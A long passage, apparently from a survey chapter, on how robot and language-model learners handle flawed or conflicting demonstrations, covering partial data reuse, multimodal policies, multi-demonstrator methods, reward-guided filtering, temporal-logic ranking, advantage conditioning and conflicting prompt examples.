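In the maze, both ways of using the jerky data succeeded, but the fixed-weight policy was twice as jerky as the other. In the sorting task, 50 demonstrations were correct and 200 put every block in the wrong bin. The fixed-weight policy learned to grasp the blocks well but sorted them badly. Using the wrong demonstrations only at low noise let the policy learn the grasp from them without copying their choice of bin, so they helped even though they made up four-fifths of the data and all had the same fault.

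On real robots, with a large public collection as the poor data, a policy trained with the method built block towers 84% taller than one trained on the good demonstrations alone, over 20 trials per policy. When Wei, Pfaff and colleagues raised the number of good demonstrations from 50 to 150 in a table-clearing task, outside data helped less, and adding it at low noise no longer helped.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfection for Precision*, call a similar method "upcycling" and tested it on a real robot. Their imprecise data came from a handheld device, which is less accurate than steering the robot itself. These are success rates over 60 trials per task:

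| Training data | 24-pin connector | Two-stage cable | Sorting bolts and nuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good data only | 48.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Plus imprecise data, at every noise level | 33.3% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus imprecise data, at high noise only | 73.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Plus the same amount of extra good data | 75.0% | 91.7% | 95.0% |

The imprecise data were almost as useful as more good data when used at the right noise level. On the connector task, lowering their weight at every noise level never beat leaving them out, but using them only at low noise gave 30.0%, so the gain came from the choice of noise level. The same recording was harmful at one noise level and useful at another, which is evidence against relying on a single confidence score per step.

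*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) reports a similar result for tasks that people can barely demonstrate. Adding failed attempts, which software had partly corrected as they happened, worked better than training on successes alone. The successes-only dataset was smaller, however, so part of the gain may come from the extra data.

Partial reuse therefore looks better than filtering when good data are scarce and the fault affects only the route or only the details. It is unclear whether partial reuse also beats careful selection, because the main comparisons filter by discarding the entire poor set. A method like CUPID might have kept some of it.

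The crossings take the wrong route but grasp and release the cup properly, so a learner could use them only at low noise. A detour that clips the corner of the laptop takes the right general route but gets a detail wrong, so it belongs at high noise. Someone still has to choose the good set. If that set consists of crossings, the classifier will admit the other crossings at every noise level.

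## What should a learner do when demonstrators disagree?

The three cup demonstrations that go left round the laptop conflict with the two that go right, although none of the five is wrong. Demonstrations can also conflict because one person is less skilled than another, or because one worries about the laptop and another doesn't. If the routes are equally good, the learner can use either. If one person is less skilled, the learner should give that person's recordings less weight. If people want different things, no single policy suits them all, and the learner has to identify whom it is working for.

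### Telling the causes apart

Lack of skill usually shows in the results. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists noisy movement, missed grasps and large differences in recording length as signs of low skill. If two people both reach the goal smoothly and in about the same time, a difference in skill probably doesn't explain why their routes differ.

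Different aims are harder to detect, and one recording per person isn't enough. Suppose eight people each carry a cup to the shelf once, and five go round the laptop while three cross it. The five may be careful and the other three may not mind about laptops, or all eight may have the same aim and go round with probability 5/8. Both explanations fit equally well. Recording four trips per person would help separate them, because someone with a 5/8 chance of going round would make the same choice on all four trips with probability only (5/8)⁴ + (3/8)⁴, or about 17%. If nearly everyone repeats their first choice, the variation comes from differences between people.

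A stable difference between demonstrators may still be only a habit. To test this, the learner can show people the other way and see whether they mind adopting it. Someone who always goes left will probably go right on request, while someone who worries about the laptop will object to crossing it.

### Why averaging fails

A policy that minimises squared error follows the average path. For the five detours, the average is (3 × 30 − 2 × 30) / 5 = 6 cm to the left of the direct line, which takes the cup over the laptop although all five people avoided it. The total squared error is 4,320 at 6 cm and 7,200 on the left-hand route, so the unsafe path fits the data better than either safe one. Minimising absolute error would give the median, 30 cm to the left, but only because most of the demonstrators went left. With an even split, every path between the two routes would have the same absolute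 error.

In *ElevateHead*, a single-author preprint, Yang (2026) compared six policies in a simulated task of passing an obstacle. One policy minimised absolute error, and the other five sampled one of the demonstrated ways. With two ways round the obstacle, the sampling policies succeeded 72 percentage points more often on average, although the confidence interval runs from 32 to 93. The gap disappeared when there was only one way, or when the average of the two ways was a safe path. It shrank to 13 points or less when the starting position gave a clue to which way to take.

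### Keeping several routes

A mixture policy represents several routes explicitly. It outputs several bell curves, each with a weight:

π(a | s) = Σ w_k · N(a; μ_k, σ_k)

For the five detours, the best fit gives a weight of 0.6 to a curve at 30 cm left and 0.4 to one at 30 cm right. The robot picks a curve according to the weights and then draws an action from it. Behavior Transformers (BeT) work similarly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes them as sorting the recorded actions into groups, predicting a group, and adding a small correction. In both cases, someone has to choose the number of curves or groups.

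Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, avoid that choice by using a diffusion policy, which the previous section introduced. The action starts as random numbers, and each round updates it:

a ← α · (a − γ · ε(s, a, k) + fresh noise)

Here ε is a network's estimate of the noise remaining in *a* at round *k*, and α and γ set the step size. The training loss is still a squared error, but the average now covers only the recorded actions that could have produced this noisy value. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 20 cm. A noisy value of 0 could have come from either detour, so the best guess at the original is still 6 cm left. A noisy value of 10 cm left has an 87% chance of coming from a left-hand detour, and the best guess moves to 22 cm left. As the noise shrinks, one route becomes increasingly likely and the action settles on it.

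A policy that keeps every route keeps the crossings too, if they are in the training data.

### Switching sides on the way

Choosing a route at random works only if the robot sticks to its choice. Suppose it picks a side five times, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, before it has moved far enough for its position to show which side it picked earlier. The chance that it picks the same side every time is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%. In the other 91% of runs it switches sides at least once, and may still be near the middle when it reaches the laptop.

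Chi and colleagues reduce the problem by predicting a sequence of actions and carrying out several before planning again. Carrying out eight steps worked best on most of their tasks, and carrying out more made the robot slow to react. But consecutive sequences can still follow different routes because each starts from its own random numbers, as *SEAM* (2026) points out. *WarmPrior* (2026) biases those numbers so that successive plans tend to follow one route, while separate runs can still take different ones. Giving the policy its own recent history also keeps it on one route, but small errors then build up and lead to situations unlike the training data.

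ElevateHead groups the demonstrations into routes, learns the states where they split, draws one route there and feeds it to the policy for the rest of the run. On a simulated kitchen with four jobs per run, it completed all four in 45.2% of runs, compared with 29.3% for BeT. Four earlier versions had each done worse than BeT on at least one task. Yang also found that a published Diffusion Policy model, with different settings and much longer training, completed all four jobs every time in the same simulator, so failure to commit to one route was probably not the main obstacle there. With 100 demonstrations instead of 400 on the obstacle task, the policy almost never committed to a route. A user can also set the route directly, for example to make the cup go left.

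### Do the benchmarks contain real disagreement?

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) dispute the standard explanation that diffusion policies succeed because they can represent several ways of doing a task. They compared flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Regression matched flow matching on most benchmarks and fell clearly behind only on a few tasks that need high precision.

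They also replaced the generative policy's action with the average of 64 samples. If the samples had followed separate routes, averaging them should have failed badly, as it does for the cup. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on a block-pushing task, from 99% to 97% in the simulated kitchen and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task. At a point where pushing from the left or the right was equally good, every sample went the same way, although Chi and colleagues had reported that their policy learned both sides of the same task equally.

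A third test used new tool-hanging data collected from a policy with no randomness, which should remove any disagreement. The generative policy still did better, 72% to 64%, but its lead was smaller than with the original human data, where it was 78% to 58%. Disagreement may therefore account for part of the advantage, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

The way people collect data may explain some of these results. A recording normally pairs each exact situation with one action. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, 2026) cites earlier findings that a diffusion policy with sparse data memorises that action. It proposes asking the demonstrator for several actions from the same state, and the resulting policies matched the demonstrator's range of behaviour more closely. Even a policy built for variety can lose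 some of it. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), the standard version left out one of the four approaches in its demonstrations.

The kitchen meets both of Yang's conditions for trouble, since the average path is unsafe and nothing at the start indicates which side to take. Yang also tried to predict which other tasks sampling would help, based on how varied the data were, but the predictions failed on all six robomimic datasets. A designer is better off checking the task for Yang's two conditions than assuming that varied data need a generative policy.

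### Combining several people's recordings

The robomimic study, by Mandlekar and colleagues, compared 200 demonstrations from one proficient operator with 300 from six operators, of whom two were good, two adequate and two inexperienced. They trained a plain cloned policy and one with a memory of recent steps. On a task that required placing a square nut on a rod, the success rates were:

| Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
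|---|---|---|
| 100 from the two good operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| The same, plus 100 from the two inexperienced ones | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All 300 from the six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 200 from one proficient operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

The inexperienced operators' recordings made one policy worse and the other better. Memory may help because the last few steps show whose style the policy is following, just as a cup already moving left shows which route it is taking. But 200 consistent demonstrations still worked better than 300 mixed ones.

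Diffusion policies have not closed this gap. On a harder two-arm task, one version of Diffusion Policy averaged 82% with the single operator's data and 46% with the six operators' data, compared with 47% and 20% for the older policy with memory. Since diffusion can represent several styles, much of the remaining loss probably comes from differences in skill. (The previous section covered methods that estimate each person's skill.)

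Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, try to prevent the conflict during recording. They begin with a base policy trained on one person's demonstrations and score each step of a new demonstration:

compatibility = 1 − min((base action − new action)² / λ, 1)

The formula applies only where the base policy is confident, meaning that five copies of it agree closely. Elsewhere the score is 1, because any demonstration in an unfamiliar state is useful. If the base policy goes left round the laptop, a step to the right scores low, but a demonstration of picking up the cup from a new part of the counter scores 1. The person sees a green or red light while recording. If more than 5% of the steps score 0, the system rejects the recording and shows the person its worst parts next to a similar base demonstration.

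In one test, a real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The base policy had learned to tip the pan forwards and succeeded 60% of the time. After four people each added five demonstrations without guidance, the average fell to 30%, partly because some tipped the pan sideways. With five guided demonstrations, the average was 85%. Everyone did the unguided round first, so practice may account for some of the gain. A simulated test randomly assigned 16 people to one condition or the other and found a smaller difference in the same direction. The base policy succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.6% after unguided demonstrations and 15.7% after guided ones. Filtering the unguided recordings afterwards raised success only to 9.7%.

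The guided participants needed only one or two rounds of feedback to change their technique, which suggests that most of their differences were habits. But the score measures only similarity to whoever recorded first. If that person carried cups over the laptop, every careful detour would get a red light. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a system that starts with demonstrations of pouring cereal before milk and then steers everyone towards that order, including people who firmly prefer to pour the milk first.

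### When people want different things

If the disagreement is about aims, the learner needs more than one reward function. In 2011 Babes-Vroman and colleagues proposed a method for inverse reinforcement learning with several intentions, which treats the group that each demonstration belongs to as unknown. It alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the probability that demonstration τ belongs to group *j*, which is proportional to ρ_j · P(τ | R_j), where ρ_j is the group's share of the demonstrations and R_j its current reward function.
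2. Re-estimate each group's share and its reward function, counting every demonstration in proportion to those probabilities.

Suppose the learner starts by assuming two equal groups, a careful one that goes round the laptop 90% of the time and a hurried one that goes round 20% of the time. A crossing then belongs to the hurried group with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%, and a detour to the careful group with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%. The next step refits both reward functions, using these probabilities as weights. As with the eight people above, a single trip per person can't confirm that the groups exist, and the method will split the data into two groups whether or not there are two.

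Separate reward functions also waste data, because each group has to learn independently that the cup belongs on the shelf. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, instead give demonstrators a common task reward and add a strategy reward for each style:

R_i(s, a) = R_task(s, a) + α_i · S_i(s, a)

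The training penalises large values of S_i, the reward for style i, so whatever the styles have in common tends to end up in R_task, the shared task reward. The method assumes that every demonstrator does the task nearly as well as possible and puts it ahead of personal style.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum that a moving cart had to keep upright, with 20 software-generated strategies such as leaning slightly left or slightly right. The inferred task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for AIRL, which fitted a single reward function to all the demonstrations. On a simulated one-legged robot that could either hop or crawl, the correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.89 for AIRL. The strategy rewards were less accurate. For the pendulum, their correlation with the true preferences averaged 0.78, compared with 0.64 for AIRL trained separately on each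 strategy.

For a physical test, ten students guided a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and its topspin shots returned 90%. The true reward for this task is unknown, so Chen and colleagues checked the inferred one by editing the recordings to look as if the ball had not been returned. The average inferred task reward dropped from 1.48 to 1.28. They also told the learner which stroke each recording showed, but demonstrations from a household may not have such labels.

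Like the shared weights in the previous section, the task reward probably follows the majority, even when the majority crosses the laptop.

### What the stated goal adds

A stated goal supplies part of the task reward directly, so the learner doesn't have to infer that part from agreement among the demonstrations. If two demonstrations pass the goal test and follow the stated rules, they differ only in style, as far as the learner has been told. The left and right detours are an example. The robot could train on only the three left-hand ones and lose little except an alternative when something blocks the left. *Much Ado About Noising* argues that in control, any action that leads to a good result will do. One reason to keep the variety is Chew Chia's finding that a policy with more diverse outputs gained more from generating several attempts and picking the best.

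Without the rule about the laptop, the crossings would count as a third style.

The stated goal may also leave out a difference that matters to someone. For example, pouring the milk first and pouring the cereal first both satisfy "a bowl of cereal with milk". Once the task reward is known, the learner can treat a consistent choice that the goal doesn't explain as a possible preference. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work that infers a person's preferences this way from several tasks with known rewards. For a single task, asking the person is easier.

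### Contradictory examples in a prompt

A language model can face the same conflict within a single prompt. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models up to eight worked examples, one of them wrong. In one task, the examples looked like "8 ? 6 = 14", and the model had to work out whether the question mark meant plus, minus or times. In the other, invented words stood for colours and objects. The models could do neither task reliably without examples, so any drop in accuracy came from the conflict in the prompt.

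A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when there were seven correct examples and only one wrong one. The prompt for the arithmetic task mentions a single operator, so the learner should follow the majority. Even if half of all examples were wrong, with the errors split evenly between the other two operators, an operator supported by seven of eight examples would be 98% likely to be correct.

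The models' wrong answers mostly followed the wrong example. When the corruption turned a correct answer into an incorrect one on the arithmetic task, the new answer used the corrupted operator in 81% of cases for one model (Qwen3-4B) and 71% for another (Llama-3.2-3B). Only two wrong operators are available, so choosing between them arbitrarily would give about 50%, and the two rates are about 31 and 21 percentage points above that. How much harm the wrong example did also depended on its position in the list, although every example carried the same evidence.

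Jiao and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers could detect both the right and the wrong operator in the early and middle layers, but a clear preference for an answer appeared only in the late layers. They traced the failure to two types of attention head, the components that move information between parts of the text. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to particular positions in the list, and their output changes sharply when the example there is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, shift their support from the right rule towards the wrong one.

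Switching off five to ten of these heads improved accuracy under corruption by up to a relative 11% for the vulnerability heads and 10% for the susceptible ones, while switching off random heads reduced it. The gain varied widely between models and never exceeded 2% for Qwen3-4B. The heads therefore contribute to the failure, but removing them does little to fix it.

The 16-point average may not hold for the strongest models, because the four models in the study were small by current standards, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The two Qwen models reasoned step by step before answering, but a single wrong example still misled them.

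## When should the goal overrule what the demonstrator did?

If most demonstrators share a mistake, a learner can't rely on their agreement to decide which actions to copy. A learner that knows the goal can instead estimate how well a demonstrated action serves it, and copy the action only if the estimate is higher than for its own choice.

### Copy only where the demonstrator does better

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, built a learner of this kind for a simulated robot arm. One network, the actor, is the policy π(s), and another, the critic, estimates Q-values. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, and also towards the demonstrated actions through this loss:

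L = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖² · 1[Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))]

The sum runs over the demonstrated steps, and *a* is the demonstrator's action. The term 1[…], which Nair and colleagues call the Q-filter, equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. It switches imitation off wherever the critic's value estimate for the policy's own action is at least as high as for the demonstrator's.

Suppose the best speed for carrying a cup is 20 cm per second, because a slower trip wastes time and a faster one spills. The Q-value of a speed is the negative of its squared distance from 20. The demonstrator moves at 10 cm per second, which has a Q-value of −100.

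- If the policy moves at 35 cm per second, its Q-value is −225, so it copies the demonstrator and slows down.
- If the policy moves at 15 cm per second, its Q-value is −25, so it ignores the demonstrator and follows the reward.

Without the Q-filter, and with equal weight on reward and imitation, the policy would settle at 15 cm per second, halfway between the best speed and the demonstrator's. Cutting the imitation weight to a tenth would bring it to about 19. This is a reason to let the weight fade during training, as goalGAIL can. But fading weakens the pull towards the demonstrations equally at every step, whether the demonstrator acted well or badly there, whereas the Q-filter can remove it at individual steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) keeps some of this pull but turns it into a soft constraint on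 the learner's exploration.

Nair and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of block stacking in virtual reality. They kept some in which a block had dropped, but rejected more than half of what they recorded because the tower fell. These are the success rates:

| Blocks | Q-filter method | Same, with some attempts starting mid-demonstration | Cloning | Reinforcement learning with HER, no demonstrations | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
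|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 4 | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 49% | 50% | not run | not run | not run |
| 6 | 4% | 32% | not run | not run | not run |

For two or three blocks, the agent was rewarded only when every block was in place. For taller towers, it earned a point for each block in place. The results for four and five blocks come from two training runs each, and those for six blocks come from one.

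The table shows the value of the whole system, not of the filter alone. Removing the filter slowed learning with three blocks and had mixed effects on taller towers. Removing the imitation loss altogether did far more harm. With four blocks, the learner then placed one more block and stopped, because continuing risked knocking over a block already earning reward. The demonstrators were right to continue here, and the learner's caution was a poor response to the reward.

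### Learning from the reward without an imitation loss

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* that the imitation loss makes a learner sensitive to bad demonstrations. Their method, Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), omits this loss. It applies the same reinforcement learning update first to the demonstrations and later to the learner's own attempts, so every demonstrated step needs a recorded reward.

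Ordinary Q-learning fails on demonstrations alone. It raises the estimate for the demonstrated action but has no data on the actions nobody took, so it may rate them just as highly. NAC defines the value of a state from the Q-values of all its actions, and derives the policy from the same numbers:

V(s) = α · log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Its main update then changes the network in the direction

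(∇Q − ∇V) · (Q̂ − Q)

where Q̂ is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose there are two actions, both with a Q-value of 0, so the policy takes each half the time. If the demonstrated action turns out one unit better than estimated, the update raises its Q-value by 0.5 times the step size and lowers the other's by the same amount. If it turns out worse, the signs reverse and the policy moves away from what the demonstrator did.

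Gao and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with two paths to the goal. The demonstrations showed only the longer one. NAC and DQfD, an earlier method that adds an imitation loss to Q-learning, both learned that path from the demonstrations. When both could then practise in the grid world, NAC found the shorter path, but DQfD stayed on the longer one.

In a driving game, Gao and colleagues made a trained agent choose its worst action 30%, 50% or 80% of the time while it recorded demonstrations. Cloning's performance dropped most and DQfD's somewhat less, while NAC still performed well. When three non-experts each recorded three hours of play, DQfD started ahead but NAC soon overtook it. However, the driving reward gave feedback at every step, which is much easier to learn from than a reward that arrives only when the cup is on the shelf.

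Letting a learner leave the demonstrated path works only if the reward is right. In the kitchen, the detours around the laptop are longer than the path over it. If the reward counts only reaching the shelf and the time taken, a learner like NAC will find the shorter path even if nobody demonstrated it.

### Demonstrations of a slightly different task

Suppose the demonstrators used a kitchen where the shelf was 5 cm lower. A robot that follows them hits the edge of the new shelf and gets no reward. As these failures accumulate, the critic lowers its estimates along the demonstrated path, and the robot begins to avoid it. The path ends 5 cm from success, but the robot goes off to search the rest of the kitchen. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, describe this failure and respond by changing the reward:

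R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and the potential Φ is any function that scores states. The discounted extra terms from a whole attempt cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), provided the potential counts as zero after the attempt ends. No action can change the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

Guo and colleagues derive the potential Φ from the demonstrations. If success is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a state ten steps from the end has a potential of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 and the next state has 0.9⁹ = 0.387. A step along the demonstrated path then earns 0.9 × 0.387 − 0.349 = 0, so it doesn't encourage the learner to follow the path. The method therefore uses a larger discount factor in the new task, and at 0.99 the same step earns 0.035. It also trains the potential towards 0 in states that no demonstration covers, so a step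 from the first state into one of these earns about −0.349. Both changes keep the learner's exploration close to the demonstrations.

In simulation, Guo and colleagues gave a robot 40 demonstrations of inserting a peg into a hole shaped like the digit 0, then asked it to learn holes shaped like 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their method did best on all four. Its lead over the same learner without shaping grew as the hole's shape and position moved further from the original. After training in simulation, a real arm succeeded in 92% to 100% of 25 trials per shape. The researchers expect the benefit to fade when the tasks have too little in common. The demonstrations came from a trained policy, so these tests don't show how the method handles human mistakes.

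Under this scheme the demonstrations affect where the learner looks first, and the goal decides what it finally does.

### Ranking demonstrations against a written requirement

A goal test marks each demonstration only as a pass or a fail. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses a formal language that gives a number instead. Signal temporal logic describes how measured quantities must behave over time, where F means "at some moment", G means "at every moment" and U means "until". Each formula gives a trajectory a robustness value, which measures how far the trajectory is from the border between satisfying the formula and violating it.

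The kitchen needs two formulas:

- F(5 − distance to the shelf spot > 0): at some moment the cup is within 5 cm of its spot on the shelf.
- G(distance to the laptop − 5 > 0): at every moment the centre of the cup is more than 5 cm outside the laptop's edge.

Suppose the shelf is 60 cm away, and a laptop 24 cm deep lies halfway. One detour, measured horizontally at five moments, looks like this:

| Moment | To the shelf spot | To the laptop | 5 − shelf distance | Laptop distance − 5 |
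|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 cm | 18 cm | −55 | 13 |
| Out to the left | 58 cm | 13 cm | −53 | 8 |
| Beside the laptop | 42 cm | 10 cm | −37 | 5 |
| Past the laptop | 32 cm | 13 cm | −27 | 8 |
| End | 1 cm | 17 cm | 4 | 12 |

The shelf requirement uses F, so its robustness is the highest value over time, which is 4. The laptop requirement uses G, so its robustness is the lowest value, which is 5. The robustness of both together is the smaller of the two, so this detour satisfies them by 4 cm. A path that crosses the laptop also scores 4 for the shelf, but the cup passes 12 cm inside the laptop's edge, so the path scores −17 for the laptop and overall.

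Puranic and colleagues rank demonstrations by a weighted sum, with more weight on requirements that must come first. If the laptop rule comes before the shelf, the weights are 0.731 and 0.269. The detour scores 0.731 × 5 + 0.269 × 4 = 4.7. A cup left on the counter, safely away from the laptop, scores −5.3, and the crossing scores −11.4.

The scores then become rewards. A good demonstration spreads its reward over all its states, while one that breaks a hard requirement, such as the laptop rule, gives a negative reward only to the states where it breaks it. The crossing therefore still doesn't count against the grasp and release in the same demonstration. During practice, the learner also ends any attempt that breaks a hard requirement. A later section covers how to enforce such rules once the robot is at work. Puranic and colleagues report better results than a standard inverse reinforcement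 learning method on grid worlds and common simulated tasks.

The robustness value can also reward an unnecessarily wide detour. If the cup is never closer to the laptop than at the two ends of the trip, the detour scores 12 for the laptop and 9.8 overall, twice the sensible detour's overall score. Puranic and colleagues suggest bounding the values to keep requirements on a similar scale, which would also limit this effect. Their extension, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023), instead rewards balance by maximising the sum of the robustness values minus λ times the differences between them. With λ = 0.9, the sensible detour gets 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 8.1 and the wide one gets 16 − 0.9 × 8 = 8.8, so the extra clearance adds only 0.7. The extension also keeps updating the reward as the learner practises, so that the learner can improve on the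 demonstrations.

Somebody still has to write the formulas, which can have gaps. For example, the shelf formula is satisfied even if the cup touches the shelf for a moment and then returns to the counter.

### Robots that learn from successes, failures and corrections

A formula for a well-folded shirt would be hard to write, but a person can easily judge whether a shirt is well folded. In *π*0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a vision-language-action model from such judgements. Their method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own successes and failures, and corrections from a person who takes over when the robot is about to fail.

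A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step then costs 1, and a failure costs a large extra amount at the end. A value network learns to predict the total from any moment, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action is how much better things went than this prediction:

A = rewards over the next N steps + V(later) − V(now)

Suppose the value network predicts 40 steps to go, and ten steps later it predicts 25. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = 5, so the robot is five steps ahead of the original prediction. If the cup slips during those ten steps and the prediction rises to 45, the advantage is −10 − 45 + 40 = −15.

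The method converts each step's advantage into a short text label, positive or negative, using a threshold for the task. It then trains the policy on all the data, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the policy always gets the positive label. Weighting steps by advantage would nearly discard the poor ones, but this method also learns from them, under the negative label.

Corrections are an exception. They always get the positive label, whatever the value network predicts, and so do the demonstrations used to start training on a particular task. Here the person overrules the learner's estimate of the goal. Amin and colleagues justify labeling corrections this way by assuming that experts always correct well, but they concede that even experts vary.

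The tests covered folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. Learning from the robot's own experience more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a stricter test, the starting policy often failed to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. On the simpler laundry task, training on the same data with advantage weighting produced a much slower robot.

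Work in 2026 has questioned several parts of the recipe. *BEE* (2026) finds that human corrections are consistent in some dimensions of a movement and variable in others. For example, they may be precise in height but loose in angle. Its method therefore keeps the policy close to the corrections only in the dimensions where they agree. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, this gave 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods of improving a robot model through practice. The comparison did not include RECAP.

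*ALOE* (2026) argues that RECAP's advantage estimates can credit meaningless moments, such as a gripper closing on nothing, and instead estimates the value of each short sequence of actions. *RePO-VLA* (2026) deliberately puts the robot in difficult situations and records recoveries. Its comparison with RECAP tested only part of RECAP and used different data, and the paper concludes that neither method dominates.

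### Can the learner trust its own estimates?

Every method that lets the goal overrule the demonstrator relies on an estimate of value, and early in training that estimate is poor. In the block-stacking experiments, Nair and colleagues tried cloning a policy first and then improving it with reinforcement learning. The critic was still untrained, and its poor estimates destroyed the cloned policy in the first round of training. The Q-filter has the same weakness, because an untrained critic may rate a clumsy action above the demonstrator's. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a margin, so the learner stops copying only when its own action looks clearly better.

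Large models can also memorise how each training attempt ended. This is a problem for RECAP because it labels the same recordings that trained its value network. If the network has memorised the outcomes, its predictions will differ little from them. *SimPT* (2026) divides the recordings into five parts, labels each with a value network trained on the other four, and smooths the predictions over time. In one test of 25 scenarios, successes rose from 18 to 24. The average gain over all its tasks was much smaller, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points.

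Even with this repair, advantage conditioning may not reliably improve on cloning, at least when the starting policy fails two times in three. On a robot chess task, *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports 32% success for plain cloning, 34% for cloning on filtered data, and 29% to 32% for several versions of advantage conditioning, including one with separately trained labels. The tests used a smaller value network because a large one had memorised its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones. The smaller network avoided the worst of this.

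A sparse goal also gives no learning signal until someone reaches it. The HER column in the stacking table is all zeros because random movements almost never grasp a block. Advantage conditioning has a similar limit. The winning entry in the online round of the LeHome Challenge, a 2026 folding contest, combined it with advantage weighting. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes the entry, explains that these methods only shift probability towards good actions the policy already produces. If every recording crosses the laptop, labelling the recordings won't teach the policy to go around it. Amin and colleagues likewise call their exploration largely greedy, and rely on corrections to supply new solutions.

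Luck can also distort the estimate. RECAP's advantage uses what happened over the next N steps, so a thrown cup that happens to land on the shelf can get a positive label, as it did under hindsight relabeling.

### What the learner does with a badly written goal

Suppose the kitchen robot's detours take 120 steps and its crossings 80, and people mark every run that leaves the cup on the shelf as a success. With five detours and three crossings, the average is 105 steps. A crossing has an advantage of +25 and a detour −15, so with a threshold of zero the robot learns that crossing is the positive action. If people instead mark the crossings as failures, with a penalty of 400 steps, each crossing counts as 480 steps and the average becomes 255. The same algorithm, applied to the same recordings, then gives detours an advantage of +135 and crossings −225.

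*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for how much a learner gains by imitating its successes when the test of success is only a proxy for what people want:

gain = Cov(A, Ã) / Ṽ

A is an action's advantage under the true goal, Ã is its advantage under the proxy, and Ṽ is the success rate measured by the proxy. The covariance is positive if actions with a higher advantage under the proxy also tend to be the ones people want.

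In the ten original demonstrations, the choice between detour, crossing and miss can be treated as a single action. The true goal is a cup on the shelf that never passed over the laptop, so 50% succeed. If the proxy checks only the shelf, its covariance with true success is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. Dividing by the proxy's pass rate of 0.8 gives a gain of 12.5 points in true success from training, but crossings also rise from 30% to 37.5%. If the proxy adds a deadline that only the crossings meet, the covariance is 0 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15, and dividing by the new pass rate of 0.3 gives a loss of 50 points. The robot would then cross over the laptop every time and always pass the proxy.

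The learner can't calculate the covariance itself, because it sees only the proxy. The five careful detours are evidence that the proxy leaves something out, but a learner that lets the goal overrule them discards that evidence. (A later section covers how a learner might use it to question the goal.)

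## What do language models learn from examples that contradict their instructions?

When the instruction and the worked examples in a prompt conflict, a language model has no critic to judge which to follow. The same problem occurs on a larger scale when developers fine-tune a model on thousands of requests and answers, and some of the answers don't follow the requests.

### Conflicts inside a prompt

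Suppose a language model writes movement plans for the kitchen robot. Its prompt includes an instruction to go around the laptop, but the example plans that follow go straight over it. The prompt's writer may have meant the instruction and pasted in careless examples, or may no longer care about the laptop and have forgotten to delete the instruction.

Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 that the writer means the instruction. Suppose also that a writer who means it contradicts it by mistake in 10% of examples, while a writer who doesn't mean it contradicts it in 90%. Each contradictory example then multiplies the odds against the instruction by nine. After one, the odds still favour the instruction by 20 to 9, but after two they are 81 to 20 against it. This assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the writer copied both examples from the same old file, they are hardly more evidence than one.

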